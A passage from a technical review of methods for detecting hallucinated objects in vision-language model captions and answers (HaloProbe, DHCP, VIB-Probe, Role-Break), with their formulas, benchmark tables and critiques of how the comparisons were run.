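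HaloProbe therefore uses two networks that each estimate the probability that a mention is faithful. A low value indicates a hallucination. In the formulas below, y is 1 for a faithful mention and 0 for a hallucinated one, xᵢ denotes the internal signals, and xₑ denotes the caption features.

The first network, f, has two layers and takes 4,102 inputs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the inputs include the mean and entropy of the attention to the 20 most attended patches, both when the model writes the object and one step later, for a total of 4,096 numbers. Three more inputs describe the model's confidence in its next token, and the last three are the mention's position, the repetition count and whether this is the object's first mention.

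Zohrabi and colleagues train f on balanced data. They repeat examples of the rarer class until faithful and hallucinated mentions are equally common among mentions with the same caption features. A late position then no longer helps to predict the label, so the network has to use the internal signals. Because both classes have a probability of 1/2, these probabilities cancel out in Bayes' rule, which leaves

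f = p(xᵢ | y = 1, xₑ) / [p(xᵢ | y = 1, xₑ) + p(xᵢ | y = 0, xₑ)].

Here p(xᵢ | y = 1, xₑ) is the probability of these internal signals at a faithful mention with the given caption features. Rearranging gives

f / (1 − f) = p(xᵢ | y = 1, xₑ) / p(xᵢ | y = 0, xₑ).

The right-hand side is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the internal signals are if the mention is faithful than if it is hallucinated.

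The second network, g, has one layer and uses only position and repetition count. It learns from the natural, unbalanced captions and estimates

g = p(y = 1 | xₑ),

the probability that a mention is faithful given only where it comes and how often the caption names the object. This is the prior, the estimate before considering any internal signals.

Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds from the two networks. If p is the final probability that the mention is faithful,

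p / (1 − p) = [f / (1 − f)] × [g / (1 − g)],

and solving for p gives

p = fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)].

Suppose a caption mentions a fork near its end. The internal signals suggest a hallucination, so f = 0.3, and 60% of mentions with these caption features are faithful, so g = 0.6. Then fg = 0.18 and (1 − f)(1 − g) = 0.28, which gives p = 0.18/0.46 = 0.39, so HaloProbe would flag the fork. If the caption mentioned the fork early instead, with the same internal signals but g = 0.95, p would be 0.89 and HaloProbe would not flag it.

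As the example shows, the final score still depends on position. The correction stops f from using position as a shortcut, and g then adds the position information back. With unlimited data and perfect training, a single network trained on natural captions would learn the same p, so any advantage of the two-part design must come from better learning with limited data.

### Detection results

Zohrabi and colleagues split the 5,000 images equally between training and testing, and used 500 separate COCO images to compare HaloProbe with other methods. They tested three VLMs with about seven billion parameters each. In the table, faithful mentions are the positive class for precision, recall and F1.

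| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.0% | 0.935 | 92.5% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| Shikra | 90.2% | 0.918 | 92.9% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 91.0% | 0.936 | 93.7% | 96.1% | 95.0% |

HaloProbe's recall of 95.8% means it accepted nearly all of LLaVA's faithful mentions. The published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that it flagged only about 60% of the hallucinations, and that nearly three quarters of the mentions it flagged were hallucinations.

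The previous best detector in the comparison, a small network that Jiang and colleagues trained on attention ratios for single heads, had an accuracy of 84.5% and an AUROC of 0.902. HaloProbe improves on it by over 5 points in accuracy and over 0.03 in AUROC. However, Zohrabi and colleagues took the figures for other methods from earlier papers, which used different test images. This affects accuracy most, because about 84% of the mentions in HaloProbe's data were real, compared with about 70% in Jiang and colleagues' data. A detector that called every mention real would score about 14 points higher on HaloProbe's data. The AUROC gain is more meaningful, but it also comes from different images.

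The comparison also leaves out two strong competitors. MetaToken had already reached 0.910 on LLaVA with similar kinds of input. Wang and Lai tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on two image collections and found that asking the model a question such as "Is there a fork in this image?", without showing it the caption, separates real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. This takes no training but needs an extra question for every object.

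Zohrabi and colleagues also replaced groups of HaloProbe's inputs with random noise to see which ones mattered on LLaVA:

| Inputs kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.935 |
| All except output confidence | 0.929 |
| All except caption features | 0.921 |
| All except attention | 0.828 |
| Caption features only | 0.817 |
| None | 0.501 |

Caption features alone reach 0.817, without any information from the image or the model's internals. That is as good as most of the untrained scores described earlier, and Chen and colleagues also call position alone a surprisingly strong baseline. Attention still improves detection a lot when the network receives each head's attention separately, which fits the results of Jiang and colleagues.

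Removing the caption features lowers performance only slightly, but HaloProbe could still depend on position, because attention falls as a caption goes on and the attention values therefore contain information about position too. A better test uses data in which faithful and hallucinated mentions are equally common at each position. On this data, f still had an AUROC of 0.877, so the internal signals contain information beyond position, although repetition could account for some of this result.

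There is less evidence that balanced training helps. On the same position-balanced test, f had an AUROC of 0.876 when trained on natural data and 0.877 when trained on balanced data. Balancing did raise accuracy at a fixed threshold, from 72.5% to 77.6%. On natural captions, the full method's AUROC was 0.935, compared with 0.922 for a single network trained without balancing or a separate prior.

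The two-part design helped more when captions broke the usual pattern, in which hallucinated mentions come later than faithful ones. Zohrabi and colleagues built a test from hallucinated mentions at positions 10 to 30 and faithful ones at positions 110 to 130. The full HaloProbe method averaged 62.3% accuracy, while a network with ordinary training averaged 52.7%, little better than guessing. HaloProbe was less misled by position, but it still misclassified more than a third of these mentions.

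### Choosing among candidate captions

A detector can also improve a VLM's captions by scoring several possible continuations and keeping the best. Sun and colleagues had tried this with their classifier. They had LLaVA generate up to three versions of each sentence, kept the one with the largest share of tokens judged accurate, and then deleted sentences whose share was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the share of captions naming an absent object (CHAIR-s) fell from 47.2% to 27.0%. Most of the improvement came from deleting sentences, since CHAIR-s already fell to 28.8% when LLaVA generated only one version of each. Recall, the share of objects in the image that the captions named, also fell from 79.5% to 71.2%.

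HaloProbe chooses between shorter pieces of text. The VLM writes five candidate continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and HaloProbe classifies every object mention in them. Each candidate gets the score

S = n_hal + p_hal − 0.1 × (n_corr + p_corr),

where n_hal and n_corr are the numbers of mentions judged hallucinated and faithful. The terms p_hal and p_corr reflect HaloProbe's confidence in these judgements and mainly serve to break ties. The procedure keeps the candidate with the lowest score, and the VLM continues from there.

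Without the confidence terms, a candidate with four faithful mentions and one hallucinated one scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A candidate with three faithful mentions and no hallucination scores −0.3 and is chosen, because lower scores are better. One hallucination raises the score as much as ten faithful mentions lower it, but the reward for faithful mentions still discourages captions that name almost nothing.

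Zohrabi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary beam search, which also keeps several candidates but ranks them by probability. They used 500 COCO images and included two newer VLMs. CHAIR-i is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated.

| Model | CHAIR-s, ordinary | CHAIR-s, HaloProbe | CHAIR-i, ordinary | CHAIR-i, HaloProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0% | 25.2% | 15.6% | 7.2% |
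| Shikra | 44.2% | 19.6% | 13.6% | 5.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8% | 15.6% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 5.2% |

The F1 score for the objects named, which also falls if a caption omits real objects, improved on ordinary beam search or stayed within 0.1 points of it for all five models. Caption selection therefore removed many hallucinations without making the captions much less complete. It needs more computation as the number of candidates grows, and it works only when the VLM samples words with some randomness, since otherwise the candidates would be identical.

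Changing the model's attention directly, as Jiang and colleagues did, can reduce hallucinations about as much as caption selection, but it can also make the writing worse. When Zohrabi and colleagues tested an attention intervention on 500 LLaVA captions, the longest repeated stretch of text grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average, and one caption repeated "rice pilaf" over and over. Caption selection avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's internals.

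With greedy decoding, the VLM can instead finish its caption and GPT-5 can then delete the objects that HaloProbe flags. This lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-s from 51.6% to 17.6%, with F1 almost unchanged. Replacing the two-part design with a single network trained on unbalanced data lowered it only to 28.8%. In caption selection, the two designs performed almost equally (25.5% against 25.2%). The design probably matters more for deletion because deletion applies a fixed threshold to each mention, whereas selection only has to rank candidate captions.

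CHAIR supplies both the training labels and the final scores for all these improvements, so its mistakes can inflate the results, especially for newer models. Wang and Lai found that 127 of the 440 hallucinations CHAIR counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions were errors, such as counting "seated" as a seat or counting the "dog" in "no dog". A probe trained on these labels can learn to flag such words, and captions that avoid them then get better CHAIR scores without being more accurate.

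## DHCP and VIB-Probe, probes on attention maps and head outputs

HaloProbe summarises each head's attention with a mean and an entropy over 20 image patches. DHCP and VIB-Probe keep far more of what the heads compute and use a neural network to find the useful part. DHCP takes every attention weight on the image as input, and VIB-Probe takes the vectors that the heads produce.

### Weights and outputs

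An attention head uses its weights A(l, h, i) to combine information from the tokens into one vector:

o(l, h) = Σᵢ A(l, h, i)·v(l, h, i).

Here v(l, h, i) is the value vector of token i, which the head computes from the token's hidden state. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this vector and the head's output o(l, h) each have 128 numbers. The layer then combines the outputs of its 32 heads and adds the result to the current token's hidden state.

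A head's attention weights show which patches it draws on, while its output also depends on what those patches contain. Suppose a head puts 30% of its weight on a spoon when the model wrongly writes "fork", and 30% on a real fork in another photograph. The weights could be identical, but the value vectors would probably differ, and so would the outputs. Head outputs could therefore help detect hallucinations where the model attends to the image as much as it does for real objects. But each output combines information from image and text tokens into one vector, so a probe cannot directly measure how much came from the image.

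### DHCP

*DHCP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on attention weights alone. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the input has one number for each combination of image token, layer and head (576 × 32 × 32 = 589,824 numbers). If the response has several tokens, DHCP averages each weight over them.

The classifier is a shallow neural network with 128 hidden units and two outputs, "hallucination" and "no hallucination". Connecting every input to the hidden units takes about 75.5 million weights. Hallucinations make up 10% to 20% of the training examples, so they are sampled more often during training to balance the classes. For InstructBLIP, which has just 32 image tokens, a second network rechecks whatever the first one flags.

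Most of the training data are yes/no questions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues followed the POPE recipe to write 326,448 questions about 18,136 COCO images and recorded each VLM's answers. They tested the detector on 81,612 questions about other COCO images and 90,000 about images from another collection, GQA. The table treats wrong answers as the positive class.

| Model | Precision, COCO | Recall, COCO | Precision, GQA | Recall, GQA |
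|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.7% | 87.7% | 41.9% | 64.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.5% | 85.9% | 36.4% | 56.1% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 66.6% | 89.0% | 34.3% | 73.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 64.1% | 78.4% | 33.4% | 83.3% |

DHCP catches most wrong answers on new COCO images with few false alarms, but on GQA most of the answers it flags are correct. The VLMs answered slightly fewer GQA questions wrongly, which lowers precision a little but cannot explain a drop this large. The detector may have learned patterns specific to COCO. Noisier labels could also contribute, because a segmentation model, rather than human annotators, labeled the objects in the GQA images.

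DHCP also does worse on errors that don't involve absent objects. AMBER is a benchmark of 14,216 yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. With InstructBLIP, DHCP caught 94.7% of the wrong answers about objects, and 95.5% of the answers it flagged were in fact wrong. For relations, it caught 92.5% of the wrong answers, but only by flagging about 82% of all the answers, and its overall accuracy was 48%.

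Captioning is closer to the problem of detecting hallucinated objects, but DHCP's results there are modest. It judged whole captions, with an F1 score of 0.758 for LLaVA and 0.451 for Qwen2.5-VL. Flagging every caption would give 0.68 and 0.39, because 52% of LLaVA's captions and 24% of Qwen's contained a hallucination. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the modest results come from averaging over tokens, since two hallucinated tokens barely change the average over a 50-token caption. In one example, they applied the trained detector to each token of a caption about kites, and it flagged a passage that described one kite as a bird or dragon. They left training on single tokens to future work.

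The DHCP paper also examines false alarms, using 27,204 questions about popular objects. When DHCP flagged a correct answer, the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" differed by 0.487 on average, compared with 0.792 for correct answers it did not flag. The paper argues that many of the flagged answers were lucky guesses and should be rechecked. This is reasonable, but it also suggests that DHCP partly measures the model's uncertainty, which the output probabilities already show. The baseline was random guessing, so the comparison does not show how much the attention weights add to those probabilities.

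For yes/no questions, a detector can correct the model by reversing every answer it flags. This raised LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE from 85.2% to 95.2%. The method doesn't work for captions, because they have no opposite answer.

Later tests of DHCP on LLaVA-1.5-7B disagree widely. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used DHCP as a baseline for a detector that tracks how attention shifts between layers. Its version of DHCP scored single object tokens and averaged the attention over heads, which discards the differences between heads that the original DHCP keeps. This version's AUROC was 0.818 on COCO captions and 0.607 on POPE, where the VIB-Probe paper reports 0.949 for DHCP. Averaging over heads may explain part of this gap. The VIB-Probe test also used teacher forcing,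 which makes wrong answers easier to detect.

### How VIB-Probe compresses head outputs

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the head outputs instead. For each token to be checked, it collects o(l, h) from all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B before the layers mix them. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so the input v has 131,072 numbers.

An encoder, a neural network with layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units followed by two further blocks, compresses v into a vector z of 256 numbers. Instead of computing each zᵢ directly, the encoder computes a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. During training it draws

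zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ·εᵢ,

where εᵢ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. In use, the probe leaves out the noise and sets zᵢ = μᵢ. A linear classifier then computes a risk score s = w·z + b and a hallucination probability p = sigmoid(s).

This design is a variational information bottleneck. The original information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed, looks for a z that minimises

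β·I(v; z) − I(z; y),

where y is the label (1 for a hallucination, 0 otherwise) and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the balance. Mutual information is hard to compute for large inputs, so Alemi and Fischer (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, worked with a bound that a neural network can optimise. VIB-Probe's version, averaged over the training examples, is

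L = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p) + β·KL,

KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1).

The first two terms of L are the ordinary logistic regression loss. KL measures how far the distribution of z for this input is from a standard normal distribution. If μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 for every input, zᵢ contains no information about v and adds nothing to KL. To transmit information, the encoder has to move μᵢ away from 0 or make σᵢ smaller, and either change increases KL.

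For example, μᵢ = 3 and σᵢ = 0.3 transmit a clear signal and add about 5.2 to KL. VIB-Probe raises β gradually to at most 0.0003, so this one number adds at most about 0.0016 to the loss. If all 256 numbers did the same, they would add up to 0.40, which is large compared with the loss of 0.69 from always answering p = 0.5. The penalty therefore pushes the encoder to use few of the numbers, or to use many of them only weakly.

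Compression should help because the input is so large compared with the labeled data. Jiang and colleagues found 6,239 object mentions in LLaVA's captions for 2,000 images, so training on 80% of such a set would use about 5,000 mentions. With 131,072 inputs per mention, a linear classifier can usually fit 5,000 labels perfectly, even if they are random. A bottleneck penalizes the network for each feature it keeps, so the network may drop features that help with only a few training examples.

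Some evidence for this comes from text models. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, found that a bottleneck reduced overfitting on seven tasks with little labeled data. It also improved results on 13 of 15 test sets that differed from the training data.

But the penalty applies to z and does not directly limit the encoder, which has over 130 million weights. The encoder could memorise the training labels and pass each one through a single number for a penalty of about 0.0016. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the bottleneck prevents overfitting in practice.

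### Detection results

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are average AUROCs over the four models, with a probe on the last hidden state for comparison:

| Benchmark | Hidden-state probe | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| AMBER | 0.749 | 0.837 | 0.845 |
| M-HalDetect | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
| COCO captions | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.750 |

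VIB-Probe leads on every benchmark, but it beats DHCP by at most 0.02. The POPE and AMBER figures come from teacher-forced answers, one right and one wrong per question, rather than the models' own mistakes.

The COCO result is low partly because the probe scores each sentence from signals at its final token, which can come long after the hallucinated object. When Wang and colleagues retrained VIB-Probe to score object mentions, its AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.910, compared with 0.752 for sentences. LLaVA-1.5-7B also generated all the COCO captions in the original test, so the other three VLMs were processing another model's text.

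VIB-Probe has a clearer advantage when the test images are altered. Zhang, Wu and colleagues rotated, blurred or changed the brightness of the test images without retraining the detectors. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VIB-Probe's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.888, DHCP's from 0.949 to 0.848 and the hidden-state probe's from 0.947 to 0.769. On COCO captions, VIB-Probe lost 0.015 and DHCP lost 0.077. DHCP has separate weights for each position in the image, so rotating an object to a new position gives DHCP an unfamiliar input. VIB-Probe uses head outputs, which should change less because they add up information over positions.

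### Turning down heads during generation

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also use the trained probe to change what the VLM writes. At each step, the probe computes the risk score s. If s is below a threshold based on the average score in the training data, the model writes its token as usual. Otherwise, the procedure identifies the heads that raise s the most.

It does this by computing the gradient g(l, h), which shows how s would change with each number in the head's output. The product

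c(l, h) = g(l, h)·o(l, h)

is then the rate at which s changes as the whole output is scaled up or down. A positive c means that turning the head down slightly should lower the risk score. The procedure selects the 5% of heads with the largest absolute values of c, about 51 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and multiplies each one's output by

α(l, h) = 1 − λ·max(0, c(l, h)), with λ = 0.001.

Selected heads with a negative c keep their full output, because reducing it would raise the score. The VLM then repeats the step with the changed outputs and picks a new token. This requires no retraining, but each intervention adds a second pass through the model.

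Suppressing heads lowered CHAIR-s on captions for 500 COCO images from 59.3% to 44.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 40.7% to 32.1% for LLaVA-1.6. PAI, an existing method that increases attention to the image and reduces the influence of the text, reached 46.7% and 35.3%. The two methods differ by nine captions on LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, suppressing heads raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 84.1% to 88.2% for LLaVA-1.6. Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not report how many real objects the captions still named, so some of the improvement in CHAIR-s could come from captions that mention fewer objects.

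VIB-Probe describes the selected heads as having a strong causal influence on hallucination, but the gradient measures only their influence on the probe's score. If the probe partly relies on a token's position in the caption, some of these heads may only carry information about that position. The changes may also be very small, since a head with c = 10 keeps 99% of its output. Turning down 51 random heads by the same amounts would be a useful control, as would picking a new token without changing any heads.

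### Is it the bottleneck or the input?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested the bottleneck by removing the KL term and keeping the rest of the network. On M-HalDetect, AUPRC fell from 0.824 to 0.719 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.808 to 0.673 for Qwen2.5-VL. They conclude that the KL term is crucial. The result shows that this very large network overfits without it, but a simpler classifier with an ordinary penalty on large weights might do just as well.

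Wang and colleagues trained such a classifier, a logistic regression on the same head outputs. These are their AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Detector | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last hidden state | 0.952 | 0.971 | 0.763 | 0.884 |
| VIB-Probe, head outputs | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.826 | 0.910 |
| Linear probe, head outputs | 0.959 | 0.975 | 0.835 | 0.922 |

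The linear probe on head outputs beat VIB-Probe on all four benchmarks. Across six VLMs, it did better in 17 of 24 comparisons, and its average lead over all 24 was about 0.005. That margin is too small to show that the linear probe is better, and Wang and colleagues, who were promoting their own detector, may not have tuned VIB-Probe as carefully as its designers did. Still, if the bottleneck were essential, VIB-Probe should have had a clear lead.

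Changing the input made a larger difference. With a linear classifier in both cases, replacing the last hidden state with head outputs raised AUROC by 0.072 on M-HalDetect, 0.038 on COCO captions and less than 0.01 on the yes/no benchmarks. Part of this gain may come from reading every layer instead of one. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues restricted VIB-Probe to layers 9 to 24 of LLaVA-1.5, its AUPRC on M-HalDetect fell from 0.824 to 0.692, and with only the first eight layers it was 0.497. The richer input therefore probably accounts for most of VIB-Probe's advantage over a hidden-state probe. The classifier still needs some protection against overfitting, but a linear probe with an ordinary regularization penalty provides this with about a thousandth of VIB-Probe's parameters.

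## Role-Break, a linear probe on how each head divides its attention

Wang and colleagues also designed their own detector, Role-Break, which takes a much smaller input than VIB-Probe. It uses only how each attention head divides its attention between the image and three kinds of text. From this, a logistic regression estimates the probability that an object mention is hallucinated.

SVAR and PAS already use parts of this information, but both average over heads. Role-Break keeps every head separate.

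### From attention weights to a score

Every token that a head can attend to comes from one of four sources: the system prompt (general instructions that precede the conversation), the image, the user's text, and the text the model has written so far. The share of attention that head h in layer l puts on source s is

π(s) = Σ (i in s) A(l, h, i),

where A(l, h, i) is the weight on token i. The four shares add up to one.

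Heads divide their attention differently. One may usually put most of its weight on the image, and another on the system prompt. Wang and colleagues call a head's average division of attention over faithful mentions its faithful role, and use the term Role-Break for departures from these roles at hallucinated mentions.

Plain shares are awkward to compare because they have a fixed total. If a head puts more attention on the caption, its other shares must fall, even if the balance among them stays the same. A drop from 2% to 1% also looks tiny next to a drop from 40% to 30%, although it is larger in proportion. The detector therefore uses logarithms of ratios between shares, three for each head:

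u₁ = √(3/4) · log[(π(system) · π(image) · π(user))^(1/3) / π(own text)],

u₂ = √(2/3) · log[π(image) / (π(system) · π(user))^(1/2)],

u₃ = √(1/2) · log[π(system) / π(user)].

The number u₁ compares attention to the model's input with attention to its output, u₂ compares attention to the image with attention to the two kinds of prompt text, and u₃ compares attention to the system prompt with attention to the user's text. Three numbers are enough because any three shares determine the fourth.

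The detector then measures how unusual each value is for that head:

rⱼ = (uⱼ − mⱼ) / dⱼ,

where mⱼ and dⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of uⱼ over the faithful mentions in the training data. The square roots in front of the logarithms cancel out in this step. Finally, the logistic regression combines the departures of all heads into p = sigmoid(w·r + b). LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads with three departures each, so there are 3,072 weights plus b to fit.

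The invented numbers below show the calculation for one head when a model wrongly writes "fork".

| Source | Typical share at faithful mentions | Share at "fork" |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 40% | 40% |
| Image | 30% | 10% |
| User's text | 10% | 10% |
| Caption so far | 20% | 40% |

At "fork", u₁ = 0.866 × log(0.159/0.40) = −0.80, u₂ = 0.816 × log(0.10/0.20) = −0.57 and u₃ = 0.707 × log(0.40/0.10) = 0.98. Suppose the head's means at faithful mentions are 0.12, 0.33 and 0.98, in line with the typical shares, and its standard deviations are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The departures are then

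r₁ = (−0.80 − 0.12)/0.40 = −2.3,

r₂ = (−0.57 − 0.33)/0.30 = −3.0,

r₃ = (0.98 − 0.98)/0.20 = 0.

This head gave unusually high attention to the caption and unusually little to the image, while the balance between the system prompt and the user's text was normal. Whether this pattern suggests a hallucination depends on the regression's learned weights for this head.

### Why the heads have to stay separate

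Wang and colleagues first studied these departures in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using captions for 500 COCO images and the questions from POPE. For most of the attention measures they tried, a high value was associated with hallucination in some heads and with faithful mentions in others. For attention to the image, the overall direction of the association reversed between captions and POPE. A fixed formula such as SVAR cannot capture these differences between heads and tasks.

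They then built the detector up one step at a time. These are AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Input to the logistic regression | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four shares, averaged over the heads in each layer | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.780 | 0.827 |
| Four shares for every head | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.851 | 0.926 |
| Full Role-Break | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.853 | 0.931 |
| Image share only, for every head | 0.963 | 0.968 | 0.834 | 0.919 |

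Keeping the heads separate adds 0.10 on captions and 0.07 on M-HalDetect. Subtracting each head's role, dividing by its standard deviation and taking log ratios add almost nothing. For the first two steps, simple algebra explains why. If x is a head's share, then

w·(x − m)/d + b = (w/d)·x + (b − w·m/d),

which is just another linear function of x. The regression can make the same predictions without knowing the role. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these steps mainly make the detector easier to interpret. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence that the division of attention across heads contains information about hallucination, but it does not show that departing from a role is what matters.

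The results also give only modest support to the paper's claim that the four-way division is uniquely suited to the task. Using the image share alone lowers the score by less than 0.02 on each benchmark. Across all the VLMs in the study, attention to the user's text alone scored 0.961 on POPE, slightly more than attention to the image alone (0.954). In a yes/no question, the user's text contains the name of the object.

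In another experiment, Wang and colleagues shuffled the departures among heads, separately for each mention. This keeps the values but removes the information about which head each one came from.

| Input | LLaVA, captions | Qwen3-VL, captions | LLaVA, POPE | Qwen3-VL, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shares, intact | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| Plain shares, heads shuffled | 0.796 | 0.742 | 0.882 | 0.905 |
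| Log ratios, intact | 0.921 | 0.885 | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| Log ratios, heads shuffled | 0.567 | 0.550 | 0.839 | 0.828 |

With log ratios, which the final detector uses, shuffling removes nearly all of the signal on captions, but much of it remains on POPE, probably because wrong answers on POPE cause larger departures overall. With plain shares, the total size of the departures has an AUROC of 0.866 for LLaVA and 0.890 for Qwen3-VL on POPE, but only 0.555 and 0.675 on captions.

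A mention's position in the caption could also produce this pattern, as it could for PAS. Wang and colleagues therefore paired each hallucinated mention with a faithful one at a nearby position in the same caption. They compared the average pattern of differences in two halves of the data and found cosine similarities between 0.757 and 0.996. Removing the normal effect of position changed these values by about 0.03, so position does not fully explain the pattern. However, the pairing does not control for repetition, which Zohrabi and colleagues found also affects attention. The detector trains on unpaired mentions, so it can still use position.

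### A common test of trained detectors

Wang and colleagues compared Role-Break with earlier detectors on the same images, repeating the split into training and test images three times. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five VLMs they tested that have about seven to nine billion parameters: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The numbers of inputs and fitted parameters are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

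| Detector | Inputs | Parameters | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 1 | 0 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.492 | 0.528 |
| Probe on last hidden state | 4,096 | 4,097 | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.749 | 0.913 |
| MetaToken | 1,034 | 1,035 | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.804 | 0.902 |
| DHCP | 590,000 | 75.5 million | 0.910 | 0.936 | 0.751 | 0.796 |
| VIB-Probe | 131,000 | 135.3 million | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.826 | 0.936 |
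| Role-Break | 3,072 | 3,073 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.842 | 0.947 |

Role-Break had the highest average on every benchmark and came first in 17 of the 20 combinations of VLM and benchmark. Its lead over VIB-Probe was small, between 0.01 and 0.02, but VIB-Probe has about 44,000 times as many parameters. Role-Break also needs little labeled data. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.936 with 50 faithful and 50 hallucinated answers, compared with 0.969 for the full training set of about 2,400 of each.

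The hidden-state probe nearly matches the best detectors on yes/no questions. It is 0.009 behind Role-Break on AMBER and 0.027 behind on POPE, where much of the gap comes from MiniGPT-4. On M-HalDetect it is 0.093 behind. The AUPRC gap there is even larger (0.557 against 0.730), so the hidden-state probe would raise many more false alarms for the same number of detected errors. A probe on a middle layer might do better.

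Qwen3.5-9B is an exception. Only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary full attention, so Role-Break has only 128 heads and 384 inputs. On this model's captions, Role-Break scored 0.960, below the hidden-state probe at 0.973 and VIB-Probe at 0.974. Detectors that need attention weights may have fewer inputs if more VLMs limit full attention to some of their layers.

DHCP's average combines very different scores across models. On captions it reached 0.933 for InstructBLIP and 0.914 for MiniGPT-4, but only 0.650 for Qwen3-VL and 0.663 for Qwen3.5. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 compress the image into a few tokens, which makes DHCP's input much smaller. For the other models, a network with tens of millions of weights was trained on captions for about 1,600 images, far less data than Zhang, Xie and colleagues designed DHCP for. The common test is fair in that it gives every detector the same data, but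 this favours small detectors.

Some of the baselines may also be weaker than they should be. Wang and colleagues' version of MetaToken combines ten statistics with the attention of every head. It scored 0.884 on LLaVA's captions, while a logistic regression on each head's image share alone scored 0.919. If MetaToken's attention inputs also measure attention to the image, as in the original design, adding ten inputs should not lower the score that much. One possible cause is that the two classifiers scale their inputs differently.

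Output probability scores far lower on captions than Chen and colleagues found, which is even harder to explain. The supplement to the Role-Break paper defines this baseline, AvgProb, as the negative log likelihood of the scored token alone, not an average over the whole response as its name suggests. The cause of the gap is therefore unknown, and the table probably understates how well output probabilities work on captions.

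The team behind VIB-Probe tested four of the same detectors on the same benchmarks and got quite different numbers. These are the AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B from Zhang, Wu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues:

| Detector | AMBER, Zhang, Wu and colleagues | AMBER, Wang and colleagues | M-HalDetect, Zhang, Wu and colleagues | M-HalDetect, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.775 | 0.971 | 0.772 | 0.763 |
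| MetaToken | 0.746 | 0.964 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| DHCP | 0.821 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.728 |
| VIB-Probe | 0.830 | 0.964 | 0.900 | 0.826 |

On M-HalDetect, the two teams' scores for the two small detectors differ by at most 0.01, but Wang and colleagues' scores are 0.07 lower for VIB-Probe and 0.15 lower for DHCP. Large networks are more sensitive to training choices, and each team had a reason to tune its own detector most carefully. If VIB-Probe can reach 0.900 on M-HalDetect, it beats Role-Break's 0.852. On AMBER, all four detectors score much higher in Wang and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues used all 14,216 questions while Zhang, Wu and colleagues sampled 5,000, but more training data seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.2 for a simple probe.

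Wang and colleagues report that Role-Break's advantage over each baseline is statistically significant, with p-values below one in a billion. The test treats 72 results as independent, although they come from repeated splits of the same four datasets. It also cannot account for how well each team tuned the baselines. The ranking of the top two detectors is therefore uncertain, but there is much stronger evidence that a linear classifier with a few thousand inputs can compete with a large network.

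### What forced answers measure

A more basic limitation of the POPE and AMBER results is that they come from teacher-forced answers. Wang and colleagues feed the model both "Yes" and "No" for each question, so half of the examples count as hallucinations regardless of how accurate the model is. This practice goes back to *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, which used it to balance right and wrong answers.

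Suppose a photograph shows no fork and the model would correctly answer "No" when asked about one. If a researcher forces it to process "Yes" instead, that answer conflicts with what the model computed from the image. A detector can pick up this conflict even if it can't detect any of the mistakes the model makes on its own.

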